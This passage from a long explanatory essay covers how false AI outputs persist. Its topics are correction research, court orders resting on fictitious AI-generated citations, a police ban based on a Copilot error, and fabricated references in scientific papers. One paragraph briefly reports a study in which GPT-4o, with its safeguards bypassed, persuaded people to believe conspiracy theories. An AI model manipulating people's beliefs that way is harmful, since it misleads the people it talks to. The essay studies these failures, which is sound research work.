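Vicente and Matute suggest that participants either were slow to start paying attention again or had learned a new rule from the bad recommendations. The second experiment described above fits the learning explanation better, because errors hardly fell once the help stopped. Participants also differed widely. The standard deviation of that 33 percent error rate was 38 points, so some participants probably copied the AI nearly every time while many others rarely did.

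The researchers simulated the AI with recommendations fixed in advance, and the participants were not doctors, so the size of the effect in a hospital could be quite different. But the effect probably isn't limited to simulated AI. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that people became more biased after repeatedly using biased systems, including a real and widely used image generator. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* also describes a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions changed after repeated exposure to a model's predictions.

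A more important limit of this evidence about corrections is that nobody told the participants which recommendations had been wrong. About 81 percent of those in the later experiment noticed some mistakes, but people can notice that a system makes mistakes without knowing which of its answers to discard. The participants had also seen the same error many times, which is more like training than like getting one wrong answer about a bridge.

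### Readers who hear it and reject it

*How corrective messages persuade in AI era* notes that people can remain unconvinced after an explicit rebuttal of a false health claim, and that it matters whether they find the correction credible. In *How to Unring the Bell*, Walter and Murphy combined the results of many experiments and found that corrections moderately influenced belief. The influence was weaker for politics and marketing than for health, and weaker for real misinformation than for claims that researchers had made up. Laboratory results may therefore overstate how well corrections work in practice.

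Researchers disagree about whether attempts to debunk false claims about science succeed on average. Chan and Albarracín (2025) found earlier that such attempts do not, and they defend that finding against Butler and colleagues in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*.

People can also resist accurate information when it is presented with values they oppose. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), a chatbot used only factual information but argued from a particular set of values. Some participants whose views conflicted with those values became more committed to their views. Few people have political views about a bridge's weight limit, so the planner is likely to accept a correction that comes with a source.

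### Readers who accept it and still use the claim

The standard demonstration of the continued influence effect uses a story about a warehouse fire. The best-known version is in Johnson and Seifert (1994), *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*. Their 1992 conference paper, *Memory and Discredited Information*, had already described the basic procedure and results.

In the 1992 paper, 64 students read 13 short messages about the fire, one to a page, without turning back. For two of the three groups, the fifth message said that a storage closet had contained cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders. One of these groups read in the next message that the closet had been empty, while the other read this in message 12, after learning about the course of the fire. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty, and never read about paint or gas.

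The students then wrote down what they remembered and spent ten minutes on an unrelated task. After that they answered ten questions about facts in the messages and ten that required inference, such as "What could have caused the explosions?" Two final questions checked whether they had noticed a correction.

Students in the control group gave an average of 1.3 answers consistent with carelessly stored flammable materials, presumably because paint and gas are natural guesses. Students who received the late correction averaged 3.5 such answers and those who received the immediate one averaged 4.0, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet everyone in the late group and 91 percent of the immediate group remembered the correction. Excluding the students who had forgotten it did not change the pattern.

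Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, report that the effect in the 1994 version was large, at about 1.5 standard deviations. They repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers and also found that the false claim kept its influence.

False claims usually have much less influence after correction than in the warehouse fire case. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. The influence remaining after correction was small (r = −0.05, about a tenth of a standard deviation) and only just statistically significant (p = .045). According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, a correction usually reduces people's reliance on a claim, but often not to the level of people who never encountered it. The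 warehouse fire seems to be an unusually strong case, so it's better evidence of why the effect occurs than of its usual size.

### Why an accepted correction can fail

The students who read the correction immediately had little chance to draw conclusions from the false claim first, yet they relied on the paint and gas just as much as those who read it later. At least some of the students must therefore have used the claim after reading that it was false. The result can't be fully explained by readers drawing conclusions before the correction and failing to trace them all afterwards.

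Another explanation is that the correction leaves a gap in the story. If the closet was empty, nothing in the messages explains the oily smoke or the explosions. In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, Johnson and Seifert (1993) tested whether the claim's role in the story mattered. One group read instead that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders, and most of them remembered this. On average, they gave only 1.13 answers that blamed such materials for the fire, compared with 3.40 for students who had read about the closet and then the correction. This suggests that remembering a mention of these materials was not enough to produce the effect.

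In a second experiment with 81 students, some were given another possible cause of the fire. After the correction, they read that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious empty drums. The table shows the average number of responses of each kind per student.

| What the students read | Inferences that fit paint and gas | Inferences that fit arson | Mentions of paint or gas as if present |
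|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Empty closet from the start, and signs of arson | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

Correction alone made almost no difference, while a correction that also gave another cause brought students' inferences close to those of students who had never read about the paint. This is good evidence for the gap explanation. But students given another cause still mentioned the paint or gas about as often as everyone else who had read about it (last column), so filling the gap did not stop them from thinking of it.

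A third explanation, about memory, fits that column better. Laurent and colleagues describe a view on which both the claim and its correction stay in memory, but a question about explosions brings the paint to mind automatically, while recalling that the closet was empty takes effort. *The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation* outlines a related theory in which the two memories become active together and compete. This explanation is compatible with nearly all the students remembering the correction when asked about it, since they may not have thought of it while answering a question about something else. Similarly, the retrained models named the right capitals when asked directly but failed the game, which required inferences from them.

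Both explanations probably hold to some extent, and under either one an alternative should help, because it completes the story and gives the reader something else to recall. The planner's correction already includes one, since 20 can replace 40. Many false outputs have no such replacement. A notice that only clears the doctor near Aachen leaves readers wondering why Google's answer named him, unless it adds that the system had mixed him up with another man.

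### Corrections of a chatbot's own errors

Most of this research used written reports rather than chatbots, but there is some reason to think the results carry over. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, about 600 people took part in an experiment with a misleading article. The article affected their reasoning whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human. There was no significant difference between the two, though the statistical evidence that the source made no difference was weak.

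*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) comes closest to the planner's situation. Sen and Lee know of no earlier work that tested how a chatbot's self-correction affects both belief and trust. Participants chatted with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which made a scripted false claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, a correction came from Drew, from an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or from a web page.

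| Source of the correction | Fall in belief (7-point scale) | Drew's trustworthiness afterwards (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 |

The source of the correction made no significant difference to belief, but people trusted Drew more when Drew made the correction. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoids damage to a chatbot's credibility. However, they compared trust only between the groups after the correction, so trust may have fallen in all three. They recruited 120 people and, judging by their statistics, analysed about 102, too few to rule out a modest difference in belief.

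The experiment also did not test for the continued influence effect. Sen and Lee asked people how strongly they believed the claim, whereas the students in the warehouse experiments kept using a claim they knew was false. Someone who now rates the spinach claim as false might still choose spinach when planning meals for a person who needs iron. The claims were also common misconceptions, so some participants may have believed them before they met Drew.

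Correction also worked well after researchers had a model argue for conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards bypassed raised people's belief in the theories. A corrective debriefing then lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. As in Sen and Lee's experiment, the researchers measured belief straight after the correction.

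The evidence on longer periods comes from chatbots that corrected people's errors rather than their own. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026), a chatbot argued against each participant's most strongly held financial misconception, and the change in belief lasted at least 10 days. In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), about 2,200 people in three countries judged images with misleading captions, and a chatbot improved their judgement by about a tenth of a standard deviation. A week later, without the chatbot, the advantage was gone. The two results are compatible, because changing one belief is different from teaching someone to recognize new falsehoods.

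The older research is still the best guide to how well late corrections work. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well after a delay, after several repetitions of the claim, or when the claim seemed to come from a credible source. They work better when they are coherent and come from the source of the error. If this holds for chatbots, a planner who has used the 40-tonne figure for months will be harder to correct than one who got it five minutes ago. The findings also suggest that a correction from the chatbot itself should change beliefs more than one from elsewhere. Sen and Lee did not find this, perhaps because their study was small.

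### Whether repeating the claim makes it stronger

A correction usually has to mention the claim it corrects, which could make the claim more familiar and so more believable. *Vaccination against misinformation* cites a report that retracting a claim can increase people's reliance on it, along with studies that suggest otherwise. This effect is separate from the better-known backfire effect that Nyhan and Reifler reported in 2010, in which corrections sometimes strengthened belief in a false claim among people whose ideology favoured it.

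In these experiments, repeating the false claim in a correction did little visible harm. All of Sen and Lee's corrections restated the claim before challenging it, and belief still fell by well over two points. The bare correction in the warehouse story named the paint and the gas cylinders, and students who read it made slightly fewer inferences about them than students who read no correction. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow, who wrote the original version of the story in 1988, compared a correction that repeated the claim with one that only alluded to it, and the claim kept its influence in both cases.

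Repeating a false claim in a correction may be riskier for people who have never seen the claim. Laurent and colleagues discuss an online experiment by Connor Desai and Reimers (2019) in which the control group read only the correction. It said that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas cylinders had been empty. The control group referred to the paint and gas as often as people who had read the false claim first. Some of them might have thought of flammable materials anyway, as the control group in the original experiment did, but the correction could also have given them the idea.

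The planner already has the figure of 40, so repeating it once in the correction does little harm. The correction could say that the limit is 20 tonnes, that the earlier answer of 40 came from an out-of-date page, and that any route or price based on that answer needs checking. These experiments didn't test the last part, but it prompts the planner to recall the correction when the old figure would otherwise come to mind.

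## What happens to court rulings and official decisions based on false outputs?

An official decision stays in force until someone with the power to change it does so. The bridge permit, for instance, remains valid until the authority revokes it, even if everyone involved knows the real limit. Court rulings are the best-documented decisions of this kind, because judges give written reasons and the losing side has a motive to check them. Courts have cancelled some rulings that relied on fictitious cases, but in a Californian dispute over a dog, the appeal court confirmed that the cases did not exist and still left the ruling in force.

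### How two fictitious cases got into a court order

*In re the Domestic Partnership of Torres Campos and Munoz* (2026), a California Court of Appeal decision, describes in unusual detail how such an error spreads. Two years after Joan Pablo Torres Campos and Leslie Munoz ended their domestic partnership, Torres Campos asked a family court in San Diego for shared custody of a dog called Kyra. Munoz objected. A paralegal friend had sent her a Reddit article about pet custody by a blogger called Sassafras Patterdale. The article described *Marriage of Twigg*, supposedly a 1984 California Supreme Court ruling, as a watershed decision requiring courts to consider the emotional well-being of the people involved. No such case exists, and the citation in the article belongs to a criminal case.

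Munoz cited *Twigg* in her written statement to the court. Her lawyer, a cousin who worked for free, cited it in a letter to the other side, along with a second fictitious case, *Marriage of Teegarden*. A real *Teegarden* exists, but it has a different date and citation and concerns financial support for a husband with lupus.

Torres Campos's lawyer apparently checked neither case. After a hearing in September 2024, the court commissioner refused his request and told his lawyer to draft the formal order, a task courts often leave to one of the parties. She cited both fictitious cases in the order as reasons for refusing her client's request, and the commissioner signed it.

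When Torres Campos appealed, Munoz's lawyer cited both cases again. Torres Campos's side then pointed out for the first time that they were invented. Munoz's lawyer replied that both were valid precedents, and gave a false date and two more false citations for *Twigg*. When the appeal court ordered her to produce a copy, she finally admitted that there was no such case. She said she had assumed someone had already checked the citations, because they were in the lower court's record.

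But they were in that record because she and Munoz had cited them. Doyle's truth maintenance programs had to ignore this kind of circular support. In *Citation Laundering*, Mixon (2026), the managing attorney of another California appeal court, describes the problem as fake cases gaining legitimacy by passing through real legal documents.

It is reasonable to infer that an AI model produced some of these false citations, but the origin of others is uncertain. The appeal court described the fictitious *Teegarden* as apparently generated by AI, and Munoz's lawyer conceded that she might have got false details about both cases from AI tools. But *Twigg* came from the Reddit article, and the court did not establish how the blogger came to cite it.

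### Why the order stood

The appeal court readily found that the commissioner erred by relying on cases that did not exist, but it did not find that the result was wrong. The commissioner could have reached the same decision under genuine law, and had also found that Torres Campos no longer had a substantial relationship with the dog because he had not visited it in the past year. The court held only that the fictitious cases might have affected how much weight the commissioner gave the parties' well-being.

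That would often be enough for a new hearing. But the court also held that Torres Campos had *forfeited* his challenge, meaning he had lost the right to raise it on appeal because he had not raised it earlier. The rule encourages people to point out errors while the trial court can still fix them, and stops them from saving an objection in case they lose. His lawyer had drafted the order he was now challenging, and the judges were confident that a timely objection would have prevented the error. They could have overlooked the forfeiture, but declined because this would have excused the lawyer's failure to check her citations.

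The court affirmed the order in March 2026 and fined Munoz's lawyer $5,000. The fine went to the court, so it did not help Torres Campos. The order remains valid, although lawyers across California can now read that *Twigg*, which it cites, is fictitious.

The State Bar of California's training materials *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* include an addition that the judges made to their opinion eight days later. Under a state standard, judges who use AI were already supposed to verify its output. But the standard appeared to cover only AI use by judges and their staff, so the commissioner in this case could have complied with it and still signed the order. The judges added that it is equally important to check the citations in orders that lawyers draft.

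### A similar order that did not survive

A Georgia court reached the opposite result on similar facts. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a husband obtained a divorce in July 2022 after publishing a notice to his wife instead of having the papers delivered to her. She had moved to Texas, and later asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The judge refused in an order that relied on two fictitious cases. The husband's lawyer had cited both cases earlier and appears to have drafted the order.

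In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), the appeal court *vacated* (cancelled) the order and told the lower court to hold a new hearing. It also imposed a $2,500 penalty on the husband's lawyer, the most the law allowed, after finding that 11 of the 15 citations in her appeal brief were either fictitious or irrelevant. The judges suspected AI but said they could only speculate, and made no finding about who or what had put the fictitious cases into the order.

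The wife had not supplied a transcript of the original hearing. Without one, an appeal court normally presumes that the lower court followed the law. The judges held that the fictitious cases were enough to rebut that presumption, because the defect was visible in the order itself. The Californian judges cited this decision. The crucial difference seems to be who wrote the order, since the Georgia appellant was challenging her opponent's draft and the Californian appellant was challenging his own lawyer's.

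The wife's victory was also limited. The court had cancelled the refusal to reopen her divorce, but the divorce would remain in force unless the lower court set it aside. The ruling came nearly three years after the decree, a delay that could not be undone.

### Rulings that judges withdrew themselves

Judges sometimes replace their own faulty rulings without an appeal. In June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion that allowed investors to continue a lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later the company's lawyers wrote to him about serious errors in the opinion. According to a letter from Senator Charles Grassley (2025), they reported that it attributed to the defendants two statements they had not made, included quotations that were not in the cases it cited, and gave the wrong outcomes for some cases. The next day Neals had the opinion removed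 from the court's public list of filings.

Neals (2025) explained the errors that October in a letter to the federal courts' administrative office. He wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and that someone had then mistakenly filed an early draft before the usual checks. He also wrote that the quick withdrawal had avoided any irreparable harm to the parties.

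Techdirt's *Judge Pulls Opinion Full Of AI-Style Hallucinations* reports that before the judge withdrew the opinion, lawyers for investors in another company, Outlook Therapeutics, had already cited it in a similar lawsuit in the same district. Outlook's lawyers then had to warn the judge in that case about the errors. Techdirt does not report that the second judge relied on the opinion, so the main effect may have been to take up the lawyers' time. Still, the false material reached another court under a federal judge's name in less than a month.

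Neals issued a new opinion in August, *Levon v. CorMedix Inc* (2025), and again let the lawsuit continue. He noted in a footnote that the court had inadvertently issued a preliminary draft and then withdrawn it. Grassley missed the footnote and complained that the new opinion did not mention the old one. Neals's explanation resembles what Caponetto calls annulment, because it treats the first opinion as something that should never have counted as a ruling. But the footnote does not list the errors, so someone who had copied a false quotation from the first opinion could read the second without learning which quotation to remove.

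A similar case arose in Mississippi the same summer. Wingate (2025), also a federal judge, wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft a temporary restraining order, which blocks an action for a short time. Again, someone had filed a draft that had not gone through the usual checks. Wingate replaced the order three days later, after the defendants asked for corrections.

Both judges removed the faulty versions from public view so that no one would cite them. Grassley asked Neals whether he would restore the original to preserve a transparent history. Hiding a document makes it harder to misuse but also harder to compare with its replacement. Neither removal was complete, because the clerks' offices keep copies, CorMedix's lawyers had attached the first opinion to their letter, and the first Mississippi order is still on the docket as an attachment to a later motion.

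### How legal databases contained a fake case

A different approach is to leave the false material visible but prevent people from using it by mistake. This worked well after *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (S.D.N.Y. 2023), the first prominent case in which lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co.*, supposedly issued by a federal appeals court in 2018. The lawyers at first stood by the fake decisions when the district court questioned them.

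Judge Kevin Castel sanctioned the lawyers in June 2023, before any ruling was based on the fictitious cases. He ordered them to write to their client and to every judge falsely named as the author of a fake decision. The order identified the people affected and required the lawyers to tell them, which most corrections of false outputs do not do.

His opinion also created a new risk, because he attached a copy of the fake *Varghese* decision, with a watermark warning against citing it. The two main American legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, added its full text to their collections. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), they also turned the citations inside it into links to other fake cases. Within a few days both companies had removed the text, added disclaimers and replaced the decision with an image. People could still read it, but the databases no longer treated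 it as law in searches and automatic links.

By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* 289 times according to Lexis and 265 times according to Westlaw. Only one other court, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had cited *Varghese*. It did so in 2026, as an example of a nonexistent case, when it fined a lawyer $2,500. So three years after the fake decision appeared in a widely read opinion, it had apparently not misled any court. The count covers only what courts wrote, and someone may have cited *Varghese* in a brief without a judge mentioning it.

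When a court opinion discusses false citations, the legal database Westlaw puts a notice near the top, usually within a day or two. The notice says that the document contains unverified citations, probably from AI tools, and that links to them are unavailable. Lexis, another legal database, is introducing a pink warning triangle and plans to let readers jump to the first suspect citation and see what is wrong with it.

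Blocking the links matters because many fictitious cases have the citation of a real case, and both databases have occasionally linked the fake case to the real one. A link from *Twigg* would have opened a real California Supreme Court decision, which might reassure a hurried reader. These measures lower b, the rate of copying in the equation for live copies, without deleting anything.

However, the databases add these notices only when a court exposes a false citation. If nobody detects that an order relies on a fictitious case, the order carries no warning.

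### What the count of cases leaves out

The same gap affects the best-known count. Charlotin, a legal scholar, keeps a database of decisions from around the world that deal with false material produced by AI. In late May 2026 it contained 1,502 cases. At the start of June, UNC Law Library found about 1,058 American cases in it, and reports that people without a lawyer were responsible for about 60 percent of these. By then, Lexis had put its notice on 889 American cases and Westlaw on 797.

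Charlotin normally adds a case to his database only if a court found, or at least implied, that someone relied on invented material. An allegation alone is not enough, except for some rulings by judges. The count therefore excludes false citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but ignored. It may also include some human errors, because Charlotin lists the use of AI as only implied for many entries.

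Most of the entries describe false citations that a court caught in somebody's filing, so the database mainly records false outputs that failed to influence a ruling. It doesn't show how many did influence one. A ruling based on false citations can easily go unnoticed, as the dog-custody order nearly did. The appeal court had dismissed Torres Campos's appeal because he missed a deadline, and refused his first request to reinstate it. If he had given up then, the order would still rest on two fictitious cases, and neither the database nor the notices would include it.

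A few entries concern judges' own rulings. Besides the New Jersey and Mississippi cases, Charlotin lists an Italian case from July 2025. The country's highest court quashed a ruling that misrepresented two earlier cases and sent the matter back. He infers that the judge who wrote the quashed ruling had used AI.

The entries also show that courts can reverse some of the financial effects. A Florida court ordered a lawyer who had repeatedly filed invented material to pay $85,567 for his opponents' legal fees. In Illinois, a lawyer who cited eight nonexistent cases in an appeal about parental rights had to give up the $6,925.62 he had earned from the appeal and pay another $1,000. But after lawyers in an Alabama case apologized profusely, the judge wrote that much of the damage was already done, including the delay and the time she and the other side had spent on the false citations.

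### Decisions outside the courts

Officials outside the courts often have no opponent who reads their evidence before they act on it. In October 2025 a safety group in Birmingham, England, barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa, on the advice of West Midlands Police. The police had cited trouble at an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham, but the two teams had played no such match. In January 2026 the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee that the error had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. He had previously told the committee it came from a web search.

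By then the supporters had missed the real match, played two months earlier. The home secretary said she had no confidence in Guildford, and he retired within days, but nobody could reverse the ban. The ban might also have gone ahead without the false output about a fictitious match. The police inspectorate found several other inaccuracies in the force's evidence and criticized the force for seeking support for a decision it already favoured.

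The Australian government had more success, because it could replace a document and recover part of a payment. Deloitte, a consultancy, had written a report for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations about the system that penalizes jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published it in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October the department published a corrected version, in which Deloitte disclosed that it had used a version of GPT-4o. Deloitte also repaid the last instalment of its fee under the contract, which was worth about A$440,000.

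The department maintained that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but readers should be cautious, because removing references that supported the recommendations should weaken at least some of the conclusions. If nothing changed, the recommendations probably never relied on those references. A dependency graph would settle the matter by showing which recommendations had another source.

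### Who did the reversing

Seven cases are too few for statistical analysis, but they allow a rough test of whether institutions or changes to a model reverse the effects of false outputs.

| Case | Who raised the error | Who acted | What changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torres Campos | The losing party, on appeal | Appeal court | The lawyer paid a fine | The custody order |
| Shahid | The losing party, on appeal | Appeal court | The wife got a new hearing | The lost time |
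| CorMedix | The company's lawyers | The same judge | A new opinion replaced the old | The citation in another lawsuit |
| Mississippi order | The defendants | The same judge | A new order replaced the old | A copy on the docket |
| Mata | The airline's lawyers | The judge and two databases | The lawyers notified those affected; the databases blocked links | The time spent on fake cases |
| West Midlands Police | Outside critics | Home secretary and chief constable | The chief constable left | The supporters' exclusion |
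| Deloitte | A university researcher | Deloitte and the department | A new report replaced the old; Deloitte repaid part of the fee | Copies of the first report |

Every reversal of a consequence came from a person or institution with authority over it, and none depended on a change to ChatGPT, Copilot or any other model. Even if OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from ever mentioning *Varghese* again, the lawyers' brief would still have been in the court's files.

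This evidence is weaker than it looks. Part of the result is true by definition, because only a court can vacate a court order, however good the model becomes. The cases also come mostly from court records, which would rarely mention a model update. We can't tell from them how many false citations better models have prevented, and a change to the model should help most with prevention. Software can also help find errors. Charlotin has built an automatic reference checker, and both Neals and Wingate use a citation-checking tool that includes AI. But Neals's and Wingate's drafts had not gone through the checks, and in each case someone still had to tell the judge about the errors.

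In all seven cases, someone outside the body that made the error raised it, usually an opponent with something to lose. Lawsuits normally involve such an opponent, though even opponents can miss a fictitious case, as Torres Campos's lawyer did. The bridge permit has no opposing party. The haulage firm wants the permit and the authority has already granted it, so neither has much reason to look up the limit again.

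## What happens to fabricated references in the scientific literature?

When a researcher copies a *fabricated reference*, a citation to a work that does not exist, from a chatbot into a paper, it usually stays there. Few readers look up more than a handful of the works a paper cites, and a paper has no opponent who gains by exposing a fake one, as a lawsuit does. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led an audit that found more than 4,000 fabricated references in biomedical papers, says in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that this contamination "does not go away when the AI gets better". Better models may invent fewer references, but they don't change the papers that already contain them.

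### Two attempts to count them

Zhao, Wang and colleagues give the larger estimate in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. Three (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) mainly host *preprints*, which authors post before peer review, and the fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical papers. The researchers estimate that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 references to works that do not exist.

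Their software first looked for each title in two large publication databases, allowing for small differences in wording. A language model then set aside references to news articles, reports and other non-academic documents, and the software searched Google Scholar for the titles that were still missing. Some titles it never found belonged to real works. A work might be obscure, the author might have translated its title, or the software might have misread the reference.

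To allow for such errors, the researchers used the years before chatbots as a baseline. The share of unmatched references was fairly steady until November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they treated that share as the method's error rate and subtracted it. In simplified form, the number of fabricated references in a month is

N = R(u − u₀)

Here R is the number of references that month, u is the share without a match, and u₀ is the share without a match in November 2022. If one month's papers contain a million references, 0.7 percent have no match, and the November 2022 share was 0.3 percent, the estimate is 4,000. The real calculation also adjusts for changes in which journals and other venues authors cite, because references to some venues are harder to match. For the last months of 2025, the researchers extended a curve fitted to the earlier months, so part of the annual total is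 a projection. As a check, eight students searched by hand for 400 of the unmatched references, and the share that did not exist was broadly what the method predicted.

The subtraction gives a total without showing which references are fake, so a publisher couldn't use it to find the ones that need correcting. It also removes the nonexistent references that people were already producing before ChatGPT, so the total measures an increase. The total is probably too low, because the researchers accepted a title as real if Google Scholar listed it with at least three citations, which excludes fabricated references that enough people have copied.

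Topaz's audit, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, produced a much smaller number. His team checked 2.5 million papers that PubMed Central had made openly available between January 2023 and February 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the software used the identifying number attached to each reference to retrieve a record, then compared that record with the citation. If they didn't match, it searched four databases for the cited title and counted the reference as fabricated if none of them had it. It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one. By 2025 the rate was one in 458, and for papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277.

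| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz's team |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 146,932 | 4,046 |
| Period | 2025 | January 2023 to February 2026 |
| Papers | Three preprint archives and PubMed Central | PubMed Central only |
| References checked | Those with a title | Those with a PubMed number |
| Kind of figure | Estimate, partly projected | Count of individual references |

The choice of archives explains only part of the gap. Zhao's team estimated that in most PubMed Central journals, between 0.11 and 0.24 percent of references were fabricated. Topaz's rate for early 2026 works out to about 0.014 percent of the references checked, roughly a tenth of Zhao's estimate for the same archive.

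The PubMed number probably accounts for most of the rest. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that Topaz's team left out the 23 percent of references that had no such number. A work that doesn't exist has no number of its own, so the audit could catch a fabricated reference only if a person or software had attached a real paper's number to it. Most fabricated references are presumably among those left out. A commenter on the Retraction Watch article made this argument and claimed to have found more than 300 suspicious papers just by searching for references that listed both "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" as authors.

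Topaz's team found that 91 percent of the references their system flagged were fabricated. But they did not measure what share of all fabricated references the system caught, as Practical Neurology (2026) notes, so their count is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the total. The increase over time is better supported than the count itself, because the team used the same method for every year. The cause of the increase is less certain, since its timing fits the spread of chatbots, allowing for the months between submission and publication, but the team also mentions *paper mills*, businesses that sell fraudulent or poor-quality papers.

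### What moderators, reviewers and publishers miss

Moderators at arXiv screen submissions before posting them, but they don't systematically check references. Zhao's team obtained 30,981 submissions that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2 percent of the references in rejected papers were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. But arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects, so an estimated 78.8 percent of the fabricated references were in papers it accepted.

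Peer review removed few of the fabricated references that remained. The researchers found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, and estimated that 85.3 percent of the fabricated references were still there. Experts on AI miss them too. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) checked papers that leading computer science conferences had accepted. At USENIX Security and NeurIPS, a major AI conference, roughly one paper in twenty from 2025 had at least two references that were probably fabricated, counting some real titles with substantially wrong authors. In one scan, the automated check cost about four cents a paper, so expense is hardly an obstacle to checking.

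A reviewer who only reads the reference list has little chance of noticing fabricated references. In one paper about urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references that Topaz's team checked were fabricated. All 18 fitted the paper's narrow topic, named real urologists as authors and had plausible dates.

Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the affected papers by the time of the audit, and had acted on about 45. Many of these papers were less than two years old, and their publishers may not have known of the problem. The figure is good evidence that publishers were not finding fabricated references themselves, but weaker evidence of what they do once somebody tells them.

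### The nonexistent paper with 43 citations

Ben Williamson, an education researcher, found that a manuscript submitted to a journal he edits cited a paper he had never written, "Education governance and datafication". In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) describes searching for the title and finding it again with a different journal, volume and page numbers, and a co-author, Nelli Piattoeva, with whom he has written other work.

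By late 2025 Google Scholar listed the paper with 43 citations. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, explains how this can happen. Google Scholar tries to match each entry in the reference lists of the papers it indexes to a document. When it finds no match, it may create a record from the reference alone, marked "[CITATION]". This is useful for real works that it can't find, such as print-only books. But a nonexistent paper can get a record the same way, with a citation count but no abstract or full text. A hurried author may take 43 citations as proof that the paper exists, and a chatbot that searches the web can make the same mistake.

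The support is circular, as it was for *Twigg* in the dog-custody case. The record exists because papers cite the title, and some of those papers may cite it because they found the record. Zhao and colleagues found that since 2024 a growing share of references lead to no publication but appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. Some of these must be real but obscure works, so the increase in their share matters more than the share itself.

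Tay says that two other indexes, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, appear to avoid creating such records by showing only references they can match to a work they hold. But if their matching is too loose, they may attach a fabricated reference to a real paper with a similar title and raise that paper's citation count. This would probably benefit researchers who are already widely cited, because Zhao's team found that fabricated references disproportionately name prolific and highly cited authors.

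Copying explains only some of the 43 citations. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarizes a later study of this reference. The study concluded that models assemble such citations from real authors, journals, dates and keywords. It examined 137 papers and found duplicates in nearly 30 percent of cases. The variety among the rest suggests that models often generated the reference anew. A corrected model would stop generating it, but authors could keep copying the versions already in print.

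Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Tay doubts those dates because the papers come from very poor sources, but he argues that people have always produced nonexistent references by merging two similar papers, misremembering a title, or copying a faulty entry from someone else's list. He cites a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that only about 20 percent of authors read the original papers they cite. In *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, Resnik and Hosseini (2026) instead suspect that people rarely invent references, and say they know of no reported cases.

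The Lancet audit gives Tay some support. It found about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers throughout 2023, when many of the papers being published must have been written before ChatGPT. Some of those four may be false alarms or the work of paper mills. So nonexistent references probably did appear before chatbots, but at well under a tenth of the rate the audit found in early 2026, which was 57 per 10,000 papers.

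### Why a retracted paper is easier to flag

Journals have a procedure for retracting real papers, and even that does not work very well. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, studied 7,813 retracted papers listed in PubMed and collected 13,252 passages, mostly single sentences, that cited one of them after the year of its retraction. Only 722 of the passages (5.4 percent) acknowledged the retraction. Authors also cited the papers in much the same parts of their articles as they had before the retraction.

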